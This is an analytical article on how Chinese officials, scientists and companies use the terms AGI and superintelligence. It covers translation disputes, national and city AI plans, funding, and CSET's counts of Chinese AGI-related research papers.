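# Chinese research and debate on AGI and superintelligence

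## What do AGI and superintelligence mean in Chinese and in English?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The leading American AI companies are openly working towards such systems. Chinese scientists and company founders also discuss them, as do officials, though more rarely. The Chinese terms do not correspond exactly to the English ones, and foreign analysts disagree about how much the Chinese state wants either AGI or superintelligence.

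That disagreement matters in Washington because American arguments about how fast to build AI often rest on a claim about what China wants. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, describes a "thank god" instinct that was once common among people who follow the rivalry. They believed Beijing saw AI mainly as a way to grow the economy, which gave the United States time to extend its lead or safety research time to catch up. If Beijing is racing for AGI, that time may not exist. Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), noted that the race to AGI had become a driving force of American technology policy while American policymakers were "still hotly debating" what Beijing wanted.

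Analysts drew opposite conclusions from an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the two dozen people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. The American Enterprise Institute's *China’s AI Strategy* stresses the state television headline about an "application-oriented approach" and concludes that China's race is to embed AI throughout its economy. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* stresses Xi Jinping's call at the same session to win the advantage in AI, and treats it as a "tacit endorsement of AGI". In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a regular participant in talks between Chinese, American and European experts attributes part of the confusion to Chinese officials saying little about AGI in public, which leaves Americans to guess at what China is doing and sometimes to suspect a hidden Manhattan Project.

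### The basic terms

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Examples include R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Many Chinese researchers doubt that language alone will be enough to reach AGI.

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists what AGI would have to do: understand images and video, keep learning, plan, reason, transfer skills between tasks, and create. A single system would be on its way to qualifying if it could keep a firm's accounts, learn an unfamiliar trade from its manuals and design a chemistry experiment, each as well as a competent person, but a program that can only play chess would not qualify even if it beat everyone.

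Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI, and some Chinese writers set it very high. In Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), Yang Yanqing of ShanghaiTech University and An Xu require a system to outperform whole organisations of tens of thousands of top experts in almost all cognitive domains. One test they propose is whether it could build a scientific theory from early physical observations without reading any human science. Working out the laws of motion from old records of the planets would be an example.

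Recursive self-improvement is when AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the same work faster. Yang and An's examples are AI systems that search for new network designs or generate their own training data by playing against themselves. Qian recounts that in January 2026 Dario Amodei of the American company Anthropic described such a cycle, in which models good at coding and research help produce the next models.

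An intelligence explosion is the very rapid rise in capability that such a cycle might set off. For example, suppose the first AI-designed generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The total of 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on never reaches 24, so every later generation arrives within two years. If each generation instead keeps taking twelve months, because chips, electricity or real-world experiments hold it up, AI improves steadily without an intelligence explosion. The Chinese phrase is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which can also refer more loosely to a "burst" of AI.

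### The Chinese vocabulary

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* is the everyday phrase for AI. *Tongyong* means "general", as in *Tongyong Qiche*, the Chinese name for General Motors, and often has the sense of "for general use". The full term can therefore mean either AI with the breadth of a human mind or AI that serves many purposes, like a general-purpose computer.

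Among researchers, though, the Chinese and English terms developed together. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a book title and thought "Real AI" too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. Part of its appeal was that it echoed psychology's "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests try to measure. Goertzel's colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept, according to William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two China specialists at CSET whom Mercy Kuo interviewed for *The Diplomat*. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order, which puts "general" first, but worried about how people would take the acronym GAI. Some CSET reports use GAI to mean AGI.

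An older phrase, *qiang rengong zhineng* (强人工智能), translates "strong AI", which has two meanings in English. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what people now call AGI, while philosophers associate it with John Searle and the question of whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel avoided the English term partly because of this ambiguity, and readers of the Chinese phrase have to check which meaning the writer intends.

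Superintelligence can be translated as *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), "super intelligence", or *chaoji rengong zhineng* (超级人工智能), "super artificial intelligence", which is the closer match for ASI. Word searches can mislead here too. DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), an English translation of the government's first big AI plan, includes "large-scale super intelligent computing support environments", which are powerful computers for running AI and are unrelated to superintelligence.

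Company leaders sometimes avoid the ambiguity by using the English acronyms. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and ASI the ultimate goal. The Chinese text that the Jamestown Foundation quotes has both acronyms in English, which makes a "general-purpose" reading unlikely.

### The translation dispute

Hannas and Chang told Kuo that people should stop arguing about the Chinese term and that both countries are "talking the same endgame". They said their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

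Their earlier *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) had a different emphasis. It argued that the Chinese term drops the link to human intelligence by placing "general" before "artificial intelligence". In the hundreds of documents they examined, the term meant a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human level, equal it or exceed it. The two positions are compatible, since a search for broad capability may well lead to AGI. But on the 2022 account, the term alone doesn't show an ambition to match human intelligence.

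A translator's note from the same centre takes the 2022 side. It accompanies *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025), an interview with Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The note defends "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean something broadly capable rather than something that resembles human cognition. That description doesn't fit Zhu, who plainly has human cognition in mind. In the interview he says general AI must complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and make decisions from its own values, and his test for it borrows from developmental tests for infants.

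Official documents are harder to interpret than Zhu. The State Council, China's cabinet, included 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 among dozens of research topics in its 2017 plan. The Jamestown Foundation translates this as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" and counts it as an early sign of an AGI goal. The DigiChina translators wrote "data-driven common AI data models and theories". Chinese grammar permits both, because *tongyong* can describe either the intelligence or the models. On DigiChina's reading, the State Council wanted mathematics that many AI systems could share. This seems more likely, because the phrase ends a list about big data and a nearby item concerns "common" models of swarm intelligence. Whichever reading is right, the State Council called elsewhere in the plan, without using the disputed term, for systems combining people and machines whose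 learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

Qian accepts the modest reading for 2017 but rejects it for 2026. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists *tongyong rengong zhineng* separately from *tongyong da moxing* (通用大模型), "general-purpose large models", so she thinks *tongyong rengong zhineng* can no longer mean versatile AI of the present kind. This is a good argument against equating the term with large models, but a weaker one against the 2022 CSET reading, in which the term covers any broadly capable AI, including kinds that never reach human level.

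### One official sentence, translated twice

The clearest place to see what hangs on the choice is a sentence from a Politburo meeting on the economy on 28 April 2023: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. It has two defensible translations:

- Attach importance to developing artificial general intelligence, create an environment for innovation, and take care to prevent risks.
- Attach importance to developing general-purpose AI, create an environment for innovation, and take care to prevent risks.

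Under the first reading, China's leaders endorsed building machines as capable as people. Officials who understood the statement that way would fund basic research on new kinds of AI, and the "risks" would include losing control of such a machine. Foreign governments would have some reason to see a race. Under the second reading, the leaders were responding to ChatGPT, then five months old, and wanted Chinese equivalents in wide use. The risks would be fraud, false information and text the censors dislike, and officials would judge success by how many firms and agencies adopted the technology.

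Xinhua, the state news agency, used the first translation, "artificial general intelligence", in *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023). ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* translated the term the same way and took it, along with earlier local uses, as a sign that Chinese officials had embraced AGI "wholesale". Jiang and Feng of the *South China Morning Post* also wrote AGI, but explained it as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies", which is close to the second meaning. Fynn Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, preferred "general artificial intelligence" and warned that the right translation varies with context. He also cited a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*, a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which does not include human-level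 ability.

The officials' next actions are better evidence than any of these translations. Within weeks, Beijing's city government issued 21 measures to promote the field, and the English version, Beijing Municipal Government (2023), uses "AGI" throughout. Six of the measures concern the practical application of "AGI technologies" in government services, medicine, science, finance, self-driving cars and city management. Banks could not use AGI for customer support in 2023, since nobody had built it, so in those passages the term has to mean large models and similar tools. AGI in the strict sense fits well in Measure 11, where the city promises to work on basic theory and on new paths through general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence (AI that learns through a body, usually a robot) and brain-inspired intelligence. Heide also found an interest in "intent alignment", meaning work to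 make models do what people intend. The city's officials acted on both readings, but gave many more of their measures to the general-purpose one.

### Who speaks with what authority

Readers of a translated statement also need to know who made it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes a method from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, and Michael Swaine, then at the Carnegie Endowment. A statement carries more weight the higher its issuer stands in the hierarchy, and a text approved by a committee outranks one signed by an individual. Applied to AI, the method gives roughly this order, though the research bodies and companies at the bottom have no settled rank among themselves.

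| Speaker | What it is | How far its statements count |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo | The Party's top leaders, under Xi Jinping | Highest authority, but its published summaries are terse and leave the detail to others |
| State Council plans | Documents from the cabinet | They direct ministries and provinces; one phrase in a long list of topics proves little |
| Ministries | For example, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Authoritative within the ministry's own field |
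| *Qiushi* | The Party's theory journal | High for a leader's text; a scholar's signed article carries much less |
| *People's Daily* | The newspaper of the Party's Central Committee | High for editorials, lower for pen-name commentaries, lower again for signed opinion |
| City and provincial governments | For example, Beijing, Shanghai and Anhui | They control local money and show how officials apply a national phrase |
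| Chinese Academy of Sciences | The state's main research academy | Good evidence of research priorities and expert opinion, not of national policy |
| State laboratories | For example, BIGAI | Directors speak for their own programmes, for which they need funds |
| Private companies | For example, Alibaba and DeepSeek | They speak for themselves, and often only for the founder |

A Five-Year Plan ranks above an ordinary State Council plan because the national legislature approves it and it sets priorities for the whole government. In a LessWrong discussion of the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant said that such plans usually influence the criteria for promoting provincial leaders. If so, a phrase in a Five-Year Plan can affect spending in a way that the same phrase in 2017 could not.

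Foreign newspapers have often quoted the *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid under the *People's Daily*, as the voice of Beijing, although Miller held that nothing in it is authoritative "in any meaningful sense". Company statements also need care. Geopolitechs reports that firms often have no shared definition of AGI, so a remark about it may be one executive's opinion.

The April 2025 study session shows how easily the levels can be confused. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University was the expert who briefed the Politburo. By Qian's account, he thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. Yet Helen Toner of CSET, in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, pointed out that the official summary of the session mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Zheng's opinions are a clue to what the leaders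 may have heard, but the "tacit endorsement" Jamestown found is an inference from a text that does not mention AGI.

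## What do Chinese government plans say about AGI?

Chinese national plans mention AGI rarely and briefly. The central government may have listed it as a research topic in 2017. It told officials to attach importance to AGI in 2023 and pledged to "explore" it in 2026. None of these mentions included a budget, a deadline or a test of success. The government has, however, set numerical targets with deadlines for the size of the AI industry and the spread of AI products.

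### The 2017 plan and its megaproject

The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*) in July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* appears only once in the Chinese original, in the disputed phrase from the list of research topics. Even if the phrase does mean AGI, the plan calls only for "research" (研究) into its mathematical models and theory.

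The State Council's numerical targets were for industry. It wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, with related industries worth ten times as much by 2030. It also wanted Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's best by 2020 and lead overall by 2030.

Some of the scientific goals went well beyond the products of the time. The State Council hoped for breakthroughs by 2025 in AI that learns autonomously and by 2030 in brain-inspired AI, and it promised to support "non-consensus" research that most experts might reject. The Jamestown Foundation also counts a call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" as a sign of an AGI goal. This is weak evidence, because the phrase comes from a passage on machine-learning theory. In that field, generalisation means handling data that a system did not meet in training,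 as a spam filter does when it catches next month's spam.

The plan also created a national AI megaproject, under a formula officials called "1+N". The "1" was a new project on basic theory and shared technology, which the Ministry of Science and Technology would run with other departments. The "N" stood for AI work inside existing programmes, such as those for chips, brain science and supercomputers. The State Council did not list AGI among the topics for the "1".

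The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates spending on the megaproject at about $300 million, which officials spread over dozens of small research projects. For comparison, Alibaba and Tencent invested $341 million in a single start-up, Zhipu. The megaproject's grants can support many university groups, but they could not pay for the giant computing clusters that American companies consider necessary for AGI.

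### What officials did after April 2023

Heide notes that a sentence in the Politburo's April 2023 meeting summary was the first in any such summary to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The Politburo left ministries and local governments to decide what the sentence required.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) made AGI a focus of a new funding round, grouping it with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. According to ChinaTalk, the projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, about a hundredth the size of the largest American clusters at that time. A *People's Daily* opinion piece published a couple of months after the Politburo's meeting explained the Politburo's term as AI that can do many tasks rather than one, and said such AI was still at an early stage. An opinion piece carries little authority, but this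 explanation is consistent with the projects the ministry was funding.

Beijing's city government moved fastest. China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) reported that officials announced the measures on 30 May at the close of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference, along with a wider plan to make the city an AI hub. The Beijing Municipal Government's opening paragraph repeats almost item for item the Politburo's other two points, about an environment for innovation and preventing risk.

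Most of the practical help was for large models. The city arranged for Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center to pool and subsidise computing power, and Heide found that large-model teams would probably get priority. A "data partnership" with nine founding members would supply training text.

Beijing's targets were in the hub plan, which aimed for a core AI industry of 300 billion yuan by 2025, growing at least 10% a year, according to the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's drafting note, *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*. Measure 11, on new paths to AGI, gives no sum of money or date. In 2024 Haidian, Beijing's university district, issued its own plan for one of those paths, embodied AI.

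Other regions used the term more loosely. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" contest in Ulanqab, a city trying to attract data-centre investors, and more than 120 companies took part. Within days, Anhui province, which had a three-year action plan for general AI, drew more than 300 teams to a similar contest. The Jamestown Foundation, which describes both contests, says some winners could get provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they moved their projects to Anhui. Both contests were for *applying* general AI, so the entrants must have been using existing technology.

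A notice that Shanghai issued in April 2025 is closer to a research agenda than to a plan for commercial applications. The city divided AGI into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence and invited teams to compete on each.

Meanwhile, the top leadership's emphasis had changed. Xinhua reported that the Politburo's instruction on AI at its April 2025 economic meeting was to speed up "AI+", the national programme for using AI throughout the economy. The instruction appeared in a passage about supporting companies and building new industries.

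### Zheng Nanning and the Politburo

On the afternoon of 25 April 2025, the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions, the leaders listen to an expert, discuss the subject and then hear a speech from Xi Jinping. The April session was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which introduces a translation of the official summary.

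The Chinese summary, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, records that Zheng Nanning explained the subject and made policy suggestions, but does not include the suggestions. Xi's speech takes up nearly all of the summary. He admitted that China was still weak in basic theory and key technologies, and said it needed breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools to win the advantage in AI. He then discussed advanced chips and basic software, followed by China's plentiful data, its complete range of industries and the many settings where it could use AI.

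The speech therefore supports part of each side's case. The famous line about winning the advantage concerns basic research, which the "application-oriented" headline leaves out. But as far as the summary shows, Xi wanted that research to bring independence from foreign technology, a goal he could have had whether or not he had ever thought about AGI.

*具身智能发展趋势与展望* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim of AI as machines that think and act like people. Such machines must solve hard problems and cope with a physical world that is complex, changing and uncertain. The paper describes embodied AI as one of the key paths to this aim, because a machine with a body can keep learning from the results of its actions, whereas a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot. On this account, a machine with human-like intelligence would have to clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, notice a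 glass sliding off the edge and do better the next time. Explaining how to clear the table, as a chatbot can, would not be enough.

Zheng and his co-authors still expect language models, along with models that combine information, physical surroundings and cognition, to speed up embodied AI. According to Qian, Zheng added at a major AI conference in July 2025 that a system should work from intentions. Given a broad objective, it would break the objective into tasks, act, and use the results to adjust its behaviour.

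The paper came out after the study session and ends with advice on how China could lead a "global race" in embodied AI. It is better evidence of what Zheng believes than of what he told the Politburo.

### AI+ sets targets for phones and agents

The State Council's AI+ action plan of August 2025 contains the most precise targets in Chinese AI policy. The full Chinese text, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), has three milestones:

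- By 2027, more than 70% adoption of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications", and deep integration of AI into six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.
- By 2030, more than 90% adoption, with the "intelligent economy" an important source of growth.
- By 2035, a new stage of the intelligent economy and intelligent society.

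The State Council uses "terminals" to mean devices such as connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home equipment and wearables. It did not explain how officials should calculate the adoption rate, or whether someone who buys an AI phone but never uses its AI functions would count. China could reach 90% adoption without any system that comes near human ability.

The State Council's text does not use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (artificial general intelligence). The Jamestown Foundation nonetheless describes the milestones in it as "AGI-linked targets" because Jamestown treats agents and large models as steps towards AGI, an argument the State Council did not make.

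Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that "you cannot find any words talking about AGI" in the "AI+" policy document. He said the government understands the importance of AGI but puts more emphasis on spreading AI through production and daily life, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. Gong is right that the document doesn't mention AGI, but he is wrong that it doesn't mention chips, since item 9 promises support for breakthroughs in AI chips.

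Item 9 also calls for faster work on very large computing clusters. The State Council supports basic theory, new model architectures and "exploration of multiple technical paths" in item 7, and in item 12 it encourages talented people to enter AI's "no man's land", meaning problems nobody has worked on yet. A laboratory that wanted to study AGI could apply under any of these headings, but ministries can carry out the plan without addressing AGI at all.

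### "Explore" in the 15th Five-Year Plan

AGI returned to national planning in March 2026. The final text of the government's 15th Five-Year Plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, mentions it in chapter 12, on computing power, algorithms and data. The government encourages innovation in multimodal AI (models that handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence (many units acting together). It also undertakes to explore paths for developing AGI (探索通用人工智能发展路径). Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates 通用人工智能 in the draft of this sentence as "artificial general intelligence".

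DigiChina's *Forum* notes that it was also the first Five-Year Plan since today's kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. The drafters had good reason to think about what they wanted from AI, and they chose quite different verbs for different technologies.

| Subject | Chapter | What the government undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, basic software | 8 | Take "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs |
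| AI applications in industry | 13 | "Seize the commanding heights" (抢占制高点) |
| Basic theory and core technology of AI | 12 | Speed up breakthroughs (加快突破) |
| Embodied AI, brain-computer interfaces, quantum technology | 5 | Turn them into new sources of economic growth |
| General-purpose and industry-specific models | 12 | Develop both in step (同步发展) |
| Very large AI computing clusters | 12 | Assess the case for building them (论证建设) |
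| AGI | 12 | Explore paths for developing it (探索) |

"Explore" is the weakest verb in the table. The government also uses it in the plan for spring and autumn school holidays and for small-scale trials of new rules. In this kind of document, it means that officials may experiment but don't have to deliver anything by 2030. Embodied AI has a stronger position because it also appears in the chapter on future industries, which the government expects to produce growth. Many Chinese scientists think AGI needs a body, while officials can support robots because the working-age population is shrinking.

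The line on computing clusters may matter more than the line on AGI. If the government came to believe that AGI depended on enormous models, it would have to concentrate its chips in a few places. *Lunzheng* (论证) is the usual word for the appraisal that comes before officials approve a big project. Its use could signal hesitation, or that officials already have a particular project in mind.

Qian correctly observes that AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary. But the text of chapter 3, which sets out the government's main goals for 2030, does not mention AI of any kind, even though Chinese leaders care about AI. The chapter gives figures for research spending (growth of at least 7% a year), unemployment, life expectancy, carbon emissions, air quality and grain. The absence of AGI from the summary is therefore only weak evidence that leaders do not care about it.

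The five-year plan gives AGI part of one sentence in chapter 12, while all of chapter 13 is about using AI in factories, schools, clinics and government offices. The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* takes the brevity as a sign that the plan's drafters probably did not understand how important AGI would be. They may equally have understood the idea and doubted it, or been unable to agree on anything longer.

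The figures again concern the deployment of AI. China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan* puts the expected size of AI-related industries at more than 10 trillion yuan ($1.47 trillion), the same figure that the State Council set for related industries in 2017. According to Xinhua, the government promised faster use of AI devices and agents and large-scale commercial application in the work report it sent to the legislature with the draft plan.

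Local officials copy the national numerical targets. In July 2026, the Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeated the target of more than 90% adoption by 2030 and added a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industry. Officials can be asked to explain why they missed either target, but the goal of exploring AGI seems to have no clear test of failure.

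### Is there central money for AGI?

No central plan from 2017 to 2026 sets aside a specific amount of money for AGI. The closest to earmarked central funding is MIIT's 2023 round, which included 1,024-processor data centres.

The central government has explicitly supported AGI research in other ways. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University founded a state key laboratory with "general artificial intelligence" in its title. Peking University describes its tasks as developing unified theories, cognitive architectures, and operating systems and programming languages for AGI, none of which is obviously aimed at selling consumer products such as AI phones. According to BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), the Ministry of Education that year also supported a scheme for training AGI researchers, started by BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun. These commitments by central bodies are stronger evidence of interest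 in AGI than the 2017 phrase. They show that the state wants some people to work on AGI, but they fall well short of a national drive to develop it.

Larger sums are available for AI in general. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. According to ChinaTalk, the money was for chips, data and algorithms, but also for robots, drones and other low-altitude aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials. The bank's chairman named computing centres as a priority, and some of the money may well help companies that hope to build AGI. But much of it would come as loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as investment, and a bank that expects repayment will usually prefer to fund a robot factory rather than theoretical research on intelligence.

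### How a phrase enters a plan, and who uses it afterwards

Qian thinks scientists brought AGI into the Five-Year Plan from below. As evidence, she compares the plan's 2026 wording with earlier statements by prominent researchers. The plan includes two ideas that they had already raised. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University spoke in 2025 about swarms of agents that create collective intelligence, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argued in 2024 for combining generalist and specialist models.

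These phrases also appear in older official documents. Swarm intelligence was one of the main research fields in the 2017 plan, under the same Chinese name, *qunti zhineng* (群体智能). In June 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation, the MIIT was telling its units to coordinate general and industry-specific models. Officials may have taken the phrases from scientists or from earlier official documents. Scientists also learn which words officials like and use them in speeches and grant applications, so shared wording does not show who used it first.

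The clearest precedent for the AGI sentence in the 2026 national plan comes from the city of Beijing. Beijing headed measure 11 in 2023 探索通用人工智能新路径, "explore new paths to AGI", and the national sentence is almost the same. The central government often lets a city try a policy before adopting it, which would explain the resemblance. If that happened here, the phrase went from the Politburo to the city in a month and from the city to the national plan in under three years. Of the three paths in measure 11, agents and embodied AI are in the 2026 sentence, but brain-inspired AI is not.

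Plans for AI applications can draw part of their authority from earlier policies on AGI. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024), written by the city's planning, industry and science officials, lists the 2023 AGI measures among the policies it implements. A later draft for the city's eastern sub-centre, the Beijing municipal government's *北京城市副中心关于支持“人工智能+”创新发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, cites that plan and the State Council's AI+ document. It would offer companies vouchers for up to 30% of the cost of renting computing power, capped at 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) a year. That would help a small firm adapt a model for hospitals, but would make no difference to anyone trying to build AGI.

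Officials also use the term broadly. In slides on the state of the "AGI industry", CCID (2025), a research institute under the MIIT, measured the industry's size by the market for large language models. That definition includes products that have been on sale for years.

Conversely, laboratories can present AGI research as AI+ work. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify research on agents and AI for science this way, and academics who write reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing or managing public data. The State Council made this easy by putting science first among its six areas for AI+. A laboratory director who believes in AGI can work towards it while promising officials a better research assistant.

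BIGAI's brochure lists among the institute's achievements the inclusion of its virtual child, Tong Tong, in Beijing's annual government work report in 2024. Zhu's team had presented Tong Tong as the world's first general intelligent agent. The city had supported BIGAI since its founding in 2020.

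## How much Chinese research is aimed at AGI?

Chinese scientists publish few papers about AGI itself, but many more about abilities that an AGI would need, such as memory, planning and common sense. Estimates of how much Chinese research is aimed at AGI depend mostly on whether they include the papers about these abilities. The most detailed counts come from William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and their colleagues at CSET, in three reports from 2022 to 2025.

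### How CSET counted

The first report, *China's Advanced AI Research*, was more a plan for monitoring China than a count. Hannas and colleagues described about 30 organisations working on mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, or brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine. They also listed Chinese and English search terms for academic databases, news and the internet.

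Some of the terms, such as "superintelligence" and "recursive self-improvement", belong to the debate on advanced AI, but others, such as "parameter" and "anomaly detection", would bring up many ordinary papers. A few look like mistakes. "Architecture search" automates the design of neural networks, but the Chinese on the list (建筑搜索) refers to the architecture of buildings. The list also includes the "relative strength index", a tool for stock traders, perhaps because it shares the abbreviation RSI with recursive self-improvement. Hannas and colleagues called the list a first attempt and expected human analysts to sort through the results.

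Hannas and colleagues tried the method on Xiamen University, where the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had run an "artificial brain" project until 2011. They searched papers from 2008 to mid-2021 for half a dozen terms from that project and, separately, for Chinese and English expressions for AGI. The number of papers fell after the project ended and later recovered. They also counted papers Xiamen researchers had written with organisations that had AGI programmes, including 93 with Tencent and 46 with Huawei. This is weak evidence, because a joint paper with Tencent could be about almost anything. Hannas and colleagues accepted that the figures showed only who worked with whom, and that they had not found a "hot" AGI programme. They still thought the university was moving back towards AGI.

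The second report, *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), is the most thorough. CSET searched international databases and CNKI, a large commercial database of Chinese journals, for papers from 2018 to 2022, the five years after the State Council's AI plan. It looked for "precursors" to AGI, meaning work on abilities or components that might help to build it, whether or not the researchers had that goal in mind. Some of the 12 categories were mental abilities, such as memory, perception, self-awareness, emotion, planning and "sensemaking", which includes common sense. The others were methods of learning, such as learning from a single example, and ways of building AI, such as robot bodies, brain-like chips, brain-inspired designs, brain-computer interfaces and generative models. CSET also collected papers that discuss AGI as a goal without working on any of these precursors.

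The first search produced about 500 papers. CSET removed pure neuroscience and set aside many of the papers on brain-computer interfaces for another study. To find more, it scored the remaining papers and looked up other work by the researchers who wrote the best ones. A subject expert's approval earned two points, while a good journal, a national funder, frequent citation and frequent downloads earned one each, and a paper needed three points to qualify. Further searches of conferences, institute websites and the work of leading scientists brought the collection to 850. Along the way, CSET discarded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, teaching, facial recognition and other subjects where it judged the technology routine.

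For the third report, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), CSET searched for papers from 2021 onwards, with mainly Chinese authors, that combined AGI (or GAI) with large language models. It found 35 in its own database and 43 on the web. The lead analyst rejected 15 of these 78 as off topic, and an expert read the other 63 and highlighted 24 that address weaknesses of language models, such as poor reasoning and invented facts. The 24 papers confirm that Chinese scientists are working on these weaknesses, but not how many doubt that language models will lead to AGI, because CSET chose the papers as examples and did not count those that take the opposite view. Zhu Songchun of BIGAI, one of the firmest doubters, is an author on six of the 24.

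### The total depends on the definition

Suppose Chinese researchers publish 100 papers on common-sense reasoning in a year. In 5, they discuss AGI. In another 35, they develop new methods that would let a machine predict, for example, that a glass will break if someone pushes it off a table. In the other 60, they use existing methods to improve customer-service chatbots. A count of papers about AGI gives 5. A count of precursors gives 40, because it includes the 35 papers with new methods regardless of the researchers' goals. A search for "common sense" gives all 100.

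CSET's real figures vary even more.

| What counts as AGI research | Chinese papers found |
|---|---|
| Papers on AGI as a goal, with no specific technical problem | 61 |
| Those papers plus the 12 kinds of precursor, after CSET's filters | 850 |
| The same, plus all the papers on brain-computer interfaces that CSET identified | Up to 4,928 |

The last row is plausible. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues treated brain-computer interfaces as one of the three main routes to general AI. A year later CSET noted that only a few of the 4,078 interface papers it had identified focused specifically on AGI.

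Grants for brain research raise the same problem. From incomplete data, Hannas and colleagues counted 118 grants for AGI precursors from China's National Natural Science Foundation in 2018 and 2019, worth $13.7 million in total. They left out two unusually large grants, worth $13.0 million together, to scientists in Wuhan for mapping and imaging the brain's connections. Including them would almost double the total. A detailed map of the brain might one day help someone build an AGI, but it would also help doctors study brain disease.

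CSET did not calculate what share of Chinese AI research its 850 papers represent, and said it had not meant them to represent the whole field. The 2022 report allows a rough comparison. The 20 Chinese institutions with the most AI papers in CNKI journals published about 16,000 in 2020 alone, counting some joint papers more than once. CSET's 850 papers average 170 a year, or about 1% of that number. The 61 papers on AGI as a goal average 12 a year, or less than 0.1%. These percentages are not true shares, because CSET collected papers by hand and must have missed many, and the 16,000 excludes every institution below the top 20. But even if CSET found only one precursor paper in ten, most Chinese AI research would still be on other topics.

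### Do the papers show an intention to build AGI?

CSET concluded that Chinese claims to be working towards AGI are genuine, partly because Chinese scientists are publishing on all the precursor topics. Scientists in any country with a large AI research community probably are too. American scientists also study memory, planning and learning from few examples, and a search of their work using CSET's 12 categories would surely find a great deal. CSET did not do that search, saying that a comparison with other countries would be useful but was not a goal of the study. Without an American baseline, the 850 papers don't show that Chinese scientists are any more interested in AGI than American ones.

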